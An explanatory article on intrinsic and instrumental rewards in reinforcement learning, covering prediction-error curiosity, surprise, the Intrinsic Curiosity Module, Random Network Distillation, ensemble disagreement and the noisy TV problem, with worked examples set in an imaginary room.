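# Rewards from Prediction Error and Stable Action Sequences in Reinforcement Learning

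## Why reward an agent for anything other than its task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The reward usually measures success at a task. It might be points in a video game, or a 1 when a robot arm lifts a block. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built agents that compute part of their reward internally, from how well they predict what will happen next or from what they can reliably bring about. Such a reward does not measure success at the task. The reasons for using one come from how ordinary reinforcement learning works and where it fails.

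### Agent, policy and return

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the readings of a robot's sensors, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly at random, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is the rule that links each state to an action. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

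The agent's objective is not the next reward but the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.90 if γ = 0.99 and about 0.35 if γ = 0.9. Because the return includes future rewards, the best policy may give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Many algorithms therefore learn a value function, which predicts the return from each state, and use it to evaluate actions long before the final reward arrives.

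This scheme doesn't specify where the reward comes from. The theory requires only a function that maps states to bounded numbers. Barto (2012) builds on this point in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* to argue for other kinds of reward. The learning algorithm works the same way whether the number represents a won game or a failed prediction.

### Sparse reward

Some tasks give a reward after almost every action. When rewards are this dense, a crude method of exploration is enough. The usual one is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Other tasks give a reward only after a long and specific series of actions, and researchers call these rewards sparse. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation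 in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) also uses. The player moves between rooms collecting keys and other objects, and the score changes only when the player finds an object or reaches an exit.

Suppose an agent is rewarded only for completing a task that takes ten steps. At each step it has four actions, only one of which is right, and any mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random completes the task with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million attempts, on average, to get its first reward. Until then every attempt scores zero, so an attempt that fails at the ninth step earns the same reward as one that fails at the first. For a task of twenty steps, the chance of success is about one in a trillion. Real tasks are often easier, since several routes may lead to the goal and mistakes may be reversible, but the main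 problem is that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Now suppose the agent receives a signal after each correct step and can continue from there. It needs four tries per step on average, so an added reward that provides this signal might reduce the total from a million tries to forty.

Designers sometimes write the missing reward signals by hand, but Aubret and colleagues note that these rewards often cause unexpected errors and usually require expert knowledge of the task. For example, to reward every step towards a goal in a maze, the designer must already know the shortest path, which is the solution to the maze.

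The alternative is a signal that the agent can compute for itself in any environment. The usual recipe adds it to the task's reward:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

The first term is the reward for the task, the second is the reward that the agent computes internally, and β (beta) sets the weight of the internal reward. If β is 0.1 and the internal reward at some step is 2, the agent receives 0.2 even if the task gives no reward there, so it has a reason to prefer that step to others. If β is zero, the agent learns only from the task reward. If β is very large, the task hardly matters, so choosing β is itself a problem. Some researchers drop the first term and let the agent learn with no task. In each case the learning algorithm is unchanged, as Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for his curious controllers of 1991.

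### Extrinsic, intrinsic and instrumental reward

The environment or the designer supplies an extrinsic reward for the task itself. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own predictions, learning or behaviour, not from success at the task. An instrumental reward is given for behaviour that is useful as a means to other ends. The main example here is a sequence of actions with a dependable result, which an agent can reuse in many tasks. These categories overlap. If the agent works out for itself that a sequence is dependable and is rewarded for that regardless of the task, the reward is both intrinsic and instrumental.

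Writers use these words differently, which can easily confuse a reader who moves between psychology and machine learning. Psychologists follow a distinction by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, described in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016). Intrinsic motivation is doing something for its "inherent satisfaction", and extrinsic motivation is doing it for its "instrumental value". For example, one student may do mathematics homework out of enjoyment, and another may do the same homework to get a good grade.

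Some papers on artificial agents distinguish epistemic from instrumental signals differently. In *Active Predicting Coding*, Ororbia and Mali (2022) built a controller for simulated robots that internally generates an epistemic signal to encourage exploration and an instrumental signal to encourage the robot to seek its goal. They tested the controller on tasks such as lifting a block, where the environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 or −1 otherwise. They use "instrumental" to mean directed at success in the current task, whereas a reward for dependable sequences may not be tied to any current task.

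The psychologists' definition is also hard to turn into a program. Oudeyer and colleagues note that a distinction based on instrumental value can be circular, because it explains that people do certain things because they are enjoyable in themselves without identifying the property that makes them enjoyable. They prefer the approach of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s listed properties such as novelty, surprisingness and complexity. These all depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what a person expected and what they saw. A program can make such comparisons, and most intrinsic rewards are based on them.

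An animal's brain produces all of its reward signals, including the one for food, and how rewarding food is depends on hunger. Curiosity, meanwhile, usually needs an object in the outside world. Barto therefore rejects the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside. The learning agent is better understood as one component of an animal or robot, and another part of the same body computes its reward. That reward can then depend on what the robot remembers, expects and believes, as well as on its battery level.

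### What the added reward is for

The most common reason is to encourage exploration. Random actions tend to cancel out, as when a step left undoes a step right, so an ε-greedy agent without any reward to follow stays near its starting point. A reward for reaching unfamiliar or badly predicted states gives the agent a direction, and something to learn from during long stretches without task reward.

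A second reason is to improve the agent's world model, its learned predictor of what it will observe after an action. An agent with a good world model can plan by comparing the likely results of actions without trying them. But it can learn to predict only what it has experienced, and a reward for prediction errors steers it towards the experience its model lacks. According to Barto, Schmidhuber treats better prediction as the sole purpose of intrinsic motivation, whereas Barto puts control first. He observes that nobody can control the weather, but forecasts are useful because they help people decide whether to carry an umbrella. He concedes that Schmidhuber would reverse the argument, and treats the dispute as open.

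If control comes first, it is natural to reward an agent for acquiring skills. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) describes an attempt to build agents that learn hierarchies of reusable skills before any particular problem calls for them. The attempt was modelled on human development, in which children learn things through play that they later put to practical use. Researchers often formalise such skills as "options". Suppose that, in the ten-step task, the agent has already learned one skill that performs the first five steps and another that performs the last five, and that it can choose a skill as if it were a single action. It now has six choices and needs two correct decisions, so a random agent succeeds about once in 36 attempts instead of once in a million. Skills help only if they suit the task, and dozens of useless ones would make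 the search harder.

A more recent reason, given in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), is that an agent must choose its own goals to keep learning indefinitely. Gershman proposes that the agent score each goal by U = V − V̂, where V is the return it would actually obtain by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. The score is positive when the agent would do better than it expects and falls to zero once the estimate is correct, so a goal stops being attractive after the agent has mastered it. This score measures an error about future reward, whereas the curious agents that descend from Schmidhuber's work mostly use errors about future observations.

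### The optimal-reward view

Each of these reasons recommends a different reward. Is there a general way to say which one is best? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answered by separating two things that designers normally treat as one: the reward that the agent learns from, and the measure by which somebody outside judges the agent's life. They call the outside measure fitness. For an animal it corresponds to reproductive success; for a machine it can be whatever the designer cares about. The best internal reward is then the one that leads to the highest fitness, even if it looks nothing like fitness. In symbols, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave them in 2010:

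r* = arg max over r of 𝔼[F(h)]

To evaluate a candidate reward r, we let an agent learn from r for a whole lifetime in an environment drawn at random from the kinds it may face, then score its history h with the fitness function F. We repeat this over many environments and keep the candidate with the highest average score. The agent never learns from F directly. If the candidates include a reward that copies F, the winner cannot do worse than that copy, and the question is whether it does better.

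In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The search covered 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too. The best penalty was 0.04, and rewards that favoured drinking too strongly kept the agent at the water when it should have been eating.

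A second experiment came closer to what people would call play. Food appeared only inside closed boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 whenever a box was half open. As a result, the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and already knew how to open them when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning to use the boxes at that point.

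The largest effect appeared in the 2010 paper, in a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, out of sight. The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for taking an action that the agent had not recently taken in the same place. Over lives of 10,000 steps, average fitness was as follows:

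| What the agent learned from | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

In the best combination, the weight on unfamiliar actions was almost seven times the weight on eating. The agent that learned from eating alone did far worse than chance because its world model treated the current observation as a complete description of the environment. The model kept predicting food where food had been before, and the agent got stuck. Comparison with this agent's figure of 1.1 somewhat overstates the benefit of the intrinsic reward, since the agent always followed its plan and had no random exploration to free it. The random agent is a fairer comparison, and the agent with the best reward still gathered nearly seven times as much food as the random one.

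These results support the claim that an intrinsic reward makes up for an agent's limitations. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited time, a stationary environment and a complete view of the state could learn the best policy from fitness alone. Agents with short lives or poor models cannot, and a reward less directly tied to fitness works better for them. The best reward therefore depends on the agent and its environment. A later paper, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulates rewards evolving through the birth and death of agents, and its results are consistent with this conclusion. Scarcer food and periodic changes in its location led to smaller rewards for movement, and too much food stopped rewards from evolving.

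On this view, extrinsic and intrinsic rewards also differ only in degree. Eating and play are both rewarding because they have tended to improve fitness, though eating is much more closely tied to it. But the view doesn't tell designers how to find a good reward. The searches above tried thousands of rewards in tiny worlds, which nobody can do for a robot or a large game. Designers instead have to guess at a reward that will work well in many settings, and Barto doubts that any single principle will cover all cases.

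### Two ideas that pull in opposite directions

Two extra rewards have attracted particular attention. One rewards the agent when its predictions fail, on the theory that failure marks something it has yet to learn. The other rewards it for finding actions with dependable results, on the theory that later success builds on them. Taken at face value, the two pull the agent in opposite directions, towards outcomes it cannot predict and towards outcomes it can. *ActPC-Chem* (Goertzel, 2024), a speculative concept paper, describes a similar opposition between an epistemic signal that encourages an agent to maximise its prediction errors and an instrumental signal that encourages it to minimise the errors that bear on its goal.

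A small imaginary room illustrates the conflict. It contains a lamp with a switch, a screen with a button, and a closed box with a lever, a knob and a lid. At each step the agent can wait, press the switch, press the button, pull the lever, turn the knob or try the lid. The box opens only if the agent uses the lever, knob and lid in that order, with nothing in between. It then falls shut, so the agent can open it again. The room has no task unless a designer adds one, for example by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever the box opens.

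| What the agent does | What happens | How well it can learn to predict the result |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Nothing changes | Perfectly |
| Presses the lamp switch | The lamp always goes on or off | Perfectly, after a few presses |
| Presses the screen button | One of four pictures appears at random | Never better than one guess in four |
| Uses lever, knob and lid in order | The box opens | Perfectly, once it knows the order |

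A reward for failed predictions favours the screen, where predictions keep failing, while a reward for dependable results favours the switch and, unless the designer defines it carefully, waiting as well. An agent that picks among the six actions at random needs 216 steps on average to open the box for the first time, so the first opening is a surprise. After enough repetitions, opening the box is as dependable as the lamp, and it requires three actions in the right order.

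## How is a reward computed from a failed prediction?

An agent that rewards itself for failed predictions has two parts that learn, the policy and the world model. In the simplest version, each time step runs as follows:

1. In state s, the policy chooses an action a.
2. The world model predicts the next observation from s and a.
3. The agent carries out the action and observes the actual result, s′.
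4. A formula turns the difference between prediction and result into a number.
5. The agent receives that number as intrinsic reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to get more of it.
6. The world model trains on what just happened, so that it makes a smaller error the next time the agent does something similar.

The agent should measure the error before the world model trains on the new step. Otherwise, the model would already have trained on the outcome it is supposed to predict, and the reward would be too small. Achiam and Sastry (2017) kept this order in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* but worked in batches. Their agent gathered many steps with one policy, scored them all with the current world model, updated the policy, and only then updated the model.

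Steps 5 and 6 work against each other because the policy learns to produce errors while the world model learns to remove them. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) describes this as a game in which one network's loss is the other's gain, and argues that generative adversarial networks, later used to generate realistic images, are trained with a simple version of it.

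### The 1991 controller and its fading reward

The first controller rewarded for prediction errors appeared in a 1990 technical report and then at a conference, in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). Earlier systems had mostly trained their world models on random actions, which wastes time on parts of the world the model already predicts well. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) instead rewarded the controller "whenever there is a mismatch" between prediction and reality.

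The controller needed a way to predict which actions would lead to errors. Schmidhuber therefore gave the world model one extra output, which learned to predict the size of the model's own next error. The controller was trained to find action sequences that increased this output. It could learn to do this by tracing the output backwards through the model to the actions that had influenced it, the same calculation used to correct errors in training neural networks.

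The reward was meant to run out. When the controller finds a situation that the world model predicts badly, it keeps returning there, so the model gets training examples from that situation and its errors shrink. The reward shrinks with them until another situation gives a larger one. Schmidhuber called this getting "bored". The reward thus encourages data collection temporarily, without anyone having to decide when to withdraw it.

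Rewarding prediction error works only if errors shrink with practice. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) conceded that the first design had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" this. If a result is random or too complicated for the model to learn, the error persists and the agent keeps receiving the reward. In 1991 he had already proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error.

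Fading rewards can cause problems even when they fade as intended. A value function learned from earlier rewards will overestimate a place where the reward has since fallen. The agent can also run out of things to learn before it has made much progress. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with prediction error as its only reward. When they ran it unchanged on the third level, it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there with the same reward, the average fell to 97. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass, and everything before the obstacle was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually deteriorated.

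### Squared error and surprise

How large an error is depends on how we measure it. The most common choice is the squared error:

r_int = ½ ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

Here ŝ′ is the predicted observation and s′ the actual one, both written as lists of numbers. Suppose the world model predicts that a robot's hand will end up at (0.2, 0.5) and it ends up at (0.4, 0.1). The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, their squares add up to 0.20, and the reward is half of that, 0.10. Some versions leave out the half or use the distance itself, as Bhaskara and Wang (2026) do in *Curiosity-Critic* when they write the 1991 reward as a modern formula. They count all of these as one kind of reward, but with squaring, an error twice as large earns four times the reward.

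The other choice needs a world model that gives a probability to every possible result. The reward is the surprise, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what then happened:

r_int = −log P(s′ | s, a)

When the logarithm is base 2, surprise is measured in bits. A result with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10. A result to which the model assigned probability 1 has none.

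The two measures are closely related. If the world model predicts a single number with a bell curve of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the surprise (now with natural logarithms) is

(s′ − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ + ½ ln 2π

If σ is fixed, only the first term varies, so surprise ranks outcomes exactly as squared error does. The two measures differ once the model learns σ, its typical error. Suppose the model has learned all it can about two sensors, one with random noise of standard deviation 1 and the other with noise of 10. The average squared difference between prediction and reading is 1 for the first sensor and 100 for the second, so an agent rewarded for squared error strongly prefers the second. The average surprise is about 1.4 for the first and 3.7 for the second, so this reward still increases with noise, but much more slowly. Both measures also depend on the units. For example, switching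 a sensor from metres to centimetres multiplies its average squared error by 10,000 and adds about 4.6 to its average surprise.

Surprise can be negative for continuous quantities, because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, a perfect prediction with σ = 0.01 has a surprise of about −3.7. In a game where the agent can die, a negative reward at every step encourages it to die early. Achiam and Sastry therefore shifted the rewards in such games so that their average was never below zero. To keep the bonus from overwhelming the task reward, they also divided its weight by the average size of the bonus in each batch whenever that average exceeded 1.

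Their reason for choosing surprise is worth following, because it shows what the formula leaves out. Ideally, they argued, the reward would measure how far the world model's probabilities are from the true ones, P*:

D(P* ‖ P) = average of [log P*(s′ | s, a) − log P(s′ | s, a)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls to zero when the model is right, even about a random event. But the agent does not know P*, so Achiam and Sastry dropped the first term, which measures the randomness of the world, and kept the second, which is the surprise. They admitted that an agent with a perfect model would then seek out the noisiest events, but replied that the bonus gives most of its benefit long before the model is perfect. Surprise did well on all their simulated control tasks, which contained no randomness, and clearly beat plain prediction error on the harder ones.

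### The lamp and the screen

We can apply both formulas to the room with the lamp, the screen and the box. Suppose the world model predicts by counting. Before the first press of the lamp switch, it gives equal probability to "the lamp changes" and "the lamp stays the same". After n presses that each changed the lamp, it gives a change a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the screen, suppose the model has already learned to give each of the four pictures a probability of 1/4. To compute a squared error, we write each result as a row of numbers, with a 1 for what happened and a 0 for every other possibility, and compare it with the row of predicted probabilities.

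| Press | Lamp: surprise (bits) | Lamp: squared error | Screen: surprise (bits) | Screen: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.375 |
| 2nd | 0.58 | 0.111 | 2.00 | 0.375 |
| 3rd | 0.42 | 0.063 | 2.00 | 0.375 |
| 11th | 0.13 | 0.007 | 2.00 | 0.375 |
| 101st | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.375 |

The first hundred presses of the switch give a total reward of less than 7 bits, while a hundred presses of the screen button give 200. Achiam and Sastry's ideal reward would eventually be zero for both. The 2 bits per press from the screen are the term they had to drop from that ideal reward.

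Suppose the bulb burns out after a thousand successful presses. The model gave this a probability of 1/1,002, so the surprise is about 10 bits, five times that of a screen press. The squared error is close to 1, its largest possible value here, but less than three times that of a screen press. Squared error is bounded when the predictions are probabilities, while surprise grows without limit the more confident the model was in a wrong prediction. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore react more strongly to a rare breakdown of something familiar than one rewarded for squared error.

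### Why raw pixels mislead

An agent that plays a video game or looks through a camera receives images, and the obvious method is to predict the brightness of every pixel in the next one. Pathak and colleagues argued that this is hard and questioned whether it is desirable. They imagined an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves are irrelevant to anything it can do.

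Squared error makes this worse because it counts every pixel equally, however little it matters. The agents in Pathak and colleagues' experiments saw images of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 in all. Suppose that leaves cover 1,000 of those pixels and that each differs from the prediction by 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their squared errors add up to 10. If a key covering 10 pixels vanishes unexpectedly and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5, their squared errors add up to only 2.5, so the agent gets four times as much reward for the leaves as for the key.

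The remedy is to predict a shorter description of the image, called its features. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) compares several ways to obtain features. Good features should be compact, so that the world model has few numbers to predict, sufficient, meaning that they keep everything important, and stable, meaning that they do not change during training. Raw pixels are sufficient and stable but far from compact. The features of a network with random, fixed connections are compact and stable but may lose something important. Learned features can keep more of what matters, but they change during training, so part of the world model's error comes from changes in what it has to predict.

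The study covered 54 standard environments. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021), which builds on it, reports that pixels did worse than the compact alternatives and that random features did surprisingly well on Atari games. The second finding is a reason not to credit too much to clever features, since much of the benefit may come from having fewer numbers to predict.

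### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues sorted everything that can change an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it does not control and that cannot affect it (such as moving leaves). They wanted features that cover the first two groups and ignore the third. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is designed to learn such features with three connected networks.

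An encoder, φ, turns the observation into a list of 288 numbers, called features. The inverse model receives the features from before and after an action, φ(s) and φ(s′), and predicts which action the agent took. This needs no human labels, because the agent's own action is the label. If the image shifts to the left, the agent probably turned right, so the encoder has to keep whatever shows the shift. The position of a leaf doesn't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep it.

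The third network, the forward model, is the world model in the usual sense. It takes φ(s) and the action a and predicts the features of the next observation. Its error is the reward:

r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The hat marks the predicted features, and η (eta) sets the scale. This is the squared error from before, computed on features instead of pixels. All three networks train together as the agent moves around, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model's errors and 0.2 on the forward model's.

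The inverse model also keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features. An encoder trained only to make the forward model's predictions easy could do this. The forward model would then never be wrong, and the reward would vanish without the agent having learned anything. But the inverse model has to identify the action from two lists of features, which is impossible if the lists are identical.

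Pathak and colleagues tested whether the features ignore irrelevant input by replacing 40% of the agent's view with random noise in a maze built from the game *Doom*. The agent started about 270 steps from its goal. With ICM it still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. They also tried rewarding agents with random numbers instead of prediction errors, and none of those agents reached the goal, so the reward evidently has to depend on what the agent can predict.

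But the noise in that test was the easiest kind to ignore, because it had nothing to do with the agent's actions. The screen in our room is harder to ignore because its picture changes only when the agent presses the button, so a change is good evidence of a press. If each observation is a single image, the inverse model can detect the change only by comparing two sets of features, so the features must differ from picture to picture. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen picture, and it keeps failing. ICM can therefore filter out only randomness that the agent doesn't trigger, which removes only part of the noisy TV problem, the tendency of such agents to stay with a source of randomness.

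The features are also supposed to include things that affect the agent but that it can't control, yet the training does little to ensure this. If the agent steps forward as a car approaches, the inverse model can identify the step from how the walls moved. The encoder may therefore leave out the car, at least until the car hits the agent and the consequences interfere with the inverse model's predictions.

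### Random Network Distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four causes of prediction error in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the target may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best model available. Only the first is a reason to explore. So instead of predicting the results of actions, they looked for a prediction problem in which the second and third causes could not arise.

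Their method, usually shortened to RND, uses two networks. The target network f receives random connections at the start and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network f̂ sees the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the difference between the two outputs:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The difference between the predictor's output and the target's is small in places the agent has visited often, because the predictor has been trained on observations from them, and large in new places. The target always produces the same output for the same observation, so there is no randomness in what the predictor has to learn, and the designer can choose a predictor capable of matching it. "Distillation" means training one network to copy another.

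The method depends on the predictor generalising badly. A perfect copy of the target would be right everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, and the reward would disappear. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of examples of another digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training does not produce a perfect copy, and the error is a rough measure of how many similar examples the predictor was trained on.

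RND measures novelty more than failed prediction, because neither network receives the action or predicts what comes next. Bhaskara and Wang describe the reward as a soft version of counting visits. The classic count-based bonus for a state visited n times is 1/n or 1/√n. Exact counts are useless with images, since the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

Apart from the lever and the knob, the room can look only sixteen different ways: lamp on or off, box open or closed, and one of four pictures on the screen. Once the agent has seen each of these many times, the predictor matches the target on all sixteen and RND gives almost no reward, even though the agent still can't predict the next picture. If the bulb then burns out and the agent presses the switch, a forward model makes a large error because the lamp stays dark. RND's error stays near zero because the agent has seen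 the lamp dark many times before. To notice when familiar things start to behave differently, an agent needs a model of what its actions do.

In a game, a novelty bonus can still rise at events that people would call important. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over an episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. It rose when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and the largest spike came when the agent first reached a torch.

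RND depends heavily on the scale of its inputs because the target network is frozen and can't adapt to very large or very small values, as most networks can. If its inputs vary too little, its outputs are almost the same for every observation, so the prediction error is always close to zero. Burda and colleagues therefore adjusted each pixel separately, subtracting its average so far and dividing by its standard deviation. A pixel with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 becomes 2.5 when its brightness is 150. They then limited the result to between −5 and 5. Without this limit, a pixel that had hardly ever changed would produce an enormous value when something appeared there. They calculated the first averages by having an agent act at random for a short time. Both RND networks received the adjusted images, but the policy did not.

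The reward needs adjusting as well, because prediction errors can be a hundred times larger in one game than in another and they shrink during training. Burda and colleagues divided the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which lets one setting work across many games. To the extent that this estimate falls with the errors, the division also offsets some of the fading of the reward that Schmidhuber had counted on. A new room still reliably earns a larger reward than an old one.

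Two equally new states may earn different bonuses because the initial gap between the two random networks' outputs is larger for some observations than for others. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of using a fixed value, then using the statistics to work out how the bonus should shrink. The analysis treats the distributions for different states as independent, but in practice a neural network estimates them, so similar states tend to have similar distributions.

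### Paying for broken confidence

All the rewards so far pay something for an error even if the agent had no idea what would happen. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, used a reward that depends on how confident the prediction was. If p is the predictor's confidence, then

r_int = 1 − p, if the prediction is correct
r_int = pⁿ, if the prediction is wrong

The exponent n controls how steeply the second reward rises with confidence. With n = 10, for example, a wrong prediction gives a reward of 0.001 if made with 50% confidence, 0.35 with 90%, and 0.90 with 99%. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist setting up an experiment with a firmly expected result and trying to get a different one. A correct prediction, however, gives the largest reward when the predictor was unsure.

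The experiment tested whether such curiosity alone would make two agents seek each other out. The agents lived on a circle and could move left, move right or stay still. Each received a signal when it crossed the other agent, a stationary object or the other agent's "shadow", which followed that agent at a fixed distance but detected nothing itself. A separate network in each agent predicted whether the next step would bring a crossing, and was trained on the recorded experience after each 100-step episode.

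At first, most of the reward came from correct but uncertain predictions, but it soon came mainly from confident predictions that failed. The agents preferred each other for a short time early in training, but over five runs they showed no lasting preference. They typically crossed an object in a predictable way, moved away, and came back to cross it again. Rewards for imitating and influencing the other agent did produce a lasting preference.

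If the predictor's confidence is accurate, predictions made with 99% confidence fail 1% of the time, and the average reward at that level is only about 0.02 because the large rewards for failure are rare. If the predictor is 99% confident but right only half the time, the average is about 0.46. The formula therefore suggests that an agent gets more reward where the predictor is overconfident, which can happen with or without another agent. Fernando and colleagues similarly conclude that every predictor has limits, and that a policy can find surprises at those limits even with an object that never moves.

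## What happens when part of the world is random?

No amount of training can remove the prediction error caused by randomness. In the imaginary room, the reward for pressing the lamp switch faded, but the screen, with its four random pictures, kept giving the same reward at every press. Splitting the squared error into two parts shows why.

### Reducible and irreducible error

Let μ be the average of all the results that could follow action a in state s, and let ŝ′ be the world model's prediction. Averaged over those results, the squared error is

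average of ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² = ‖μ − ŝ′‖² + average of ‖s′ − μ‖²

The term ‖μ − ŝ′‖² is the reducible, or epistemic, error. It measures how far the prediction is from the best one available, and more data can reduce it to zero. The remaining term, the variance of the results, is the irreducible, or aleatoric, error. It does not depend on the prediction, so training cannot change it.

Suppose the model initially gives the first picture on the screen a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The reducible error is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27 and the irreducible error is 0.75. With the usual factor of one half, the agent earns 0.51 per press on average. Once the model has learned that all four pictures are equally likely, the agent still earns 0.375 per press. The lamp has no irreducible error, so the agent earns nothing from it once the model has learned what the switch does.

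Surprise has the same defect, since the screen gives 2 bits per press even when the world model is perfect. Results that are too complicated for the model to learn cause the same problem as truly random ones. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key will end up, but this is so hard to calculate that the robot could keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else.

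### Noise the agent can switch on

Noise can mislead an agent when the amount of noise depends on what the agent does. For example, a flickering television in one room of a house rewards the agent for staying in that room, or for pressing the button if the television has a remote control. If a camera instead adds the same amount of grain to every image, it adds the same amount v to the reward at every step. This raises the return of every policy by v/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the policies does not change, except that in a task that can end early the agent gains a reason to keep it going.

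Researchers often make Atari games random with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) notes that this happens whatever the policy is, so an agent cannot trap itself by choosing actions that produce noise. Good results with sticky actions are therefore weak evidence that a method can resist noise the agent can trigger, such as a television it controls with a remote.

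### The television in the maze

The noisy TV problem was a thought experiment until *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested it literally. The researchers had not noticed the effect in their games, so they built a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its task reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

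Without a television, an agent trained only on the task reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time, whether they predicted random features or the inverse-model features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). The researchers then added a television and an extra action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

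The study does not explain how the agents escaped the television. Perhaps unfamiliar rooms also produced prediction errors, so the agents did not spend all their time at the television, and they then reached the goal by chance and learned from the task reward. Most of the study's curves average three runs, too few to show how often an agent escapes.

The ordinary game *Bank Heist* contains a trap of this kind. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ICM agent with no task reward explored at first, then settled into repeatedly leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite. It could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions.

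### Disagreement among several models

One repair is to ignore the error and measure how far several world models differ from one another. With k models f₁ to f_k and their average prediction f̄, the reward is

r_int = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Pathak and colleagues used five models, each with different random starting connections and trained on its own random resample of the agent's experience. The models' predictions differ in unfamiliar places. With enough data they all converge on the average result, even for a random event, so the reward for disagreement disappears.

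If each model of the screen learned how often each picture occurred in its own sample, the disagreement after n presses would be about 0.75/n, or 0.075 after ten presses and 0.0075 after a hundred. The squared error would not shrink. The agent therefore still gets some reward for noise, but less as it keeps pressing. The models of the lamp agree much sooner because every resample contains the same result.

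The formula does not include the actual result s′, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm directly on the disagreement. After 700 training actions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements.

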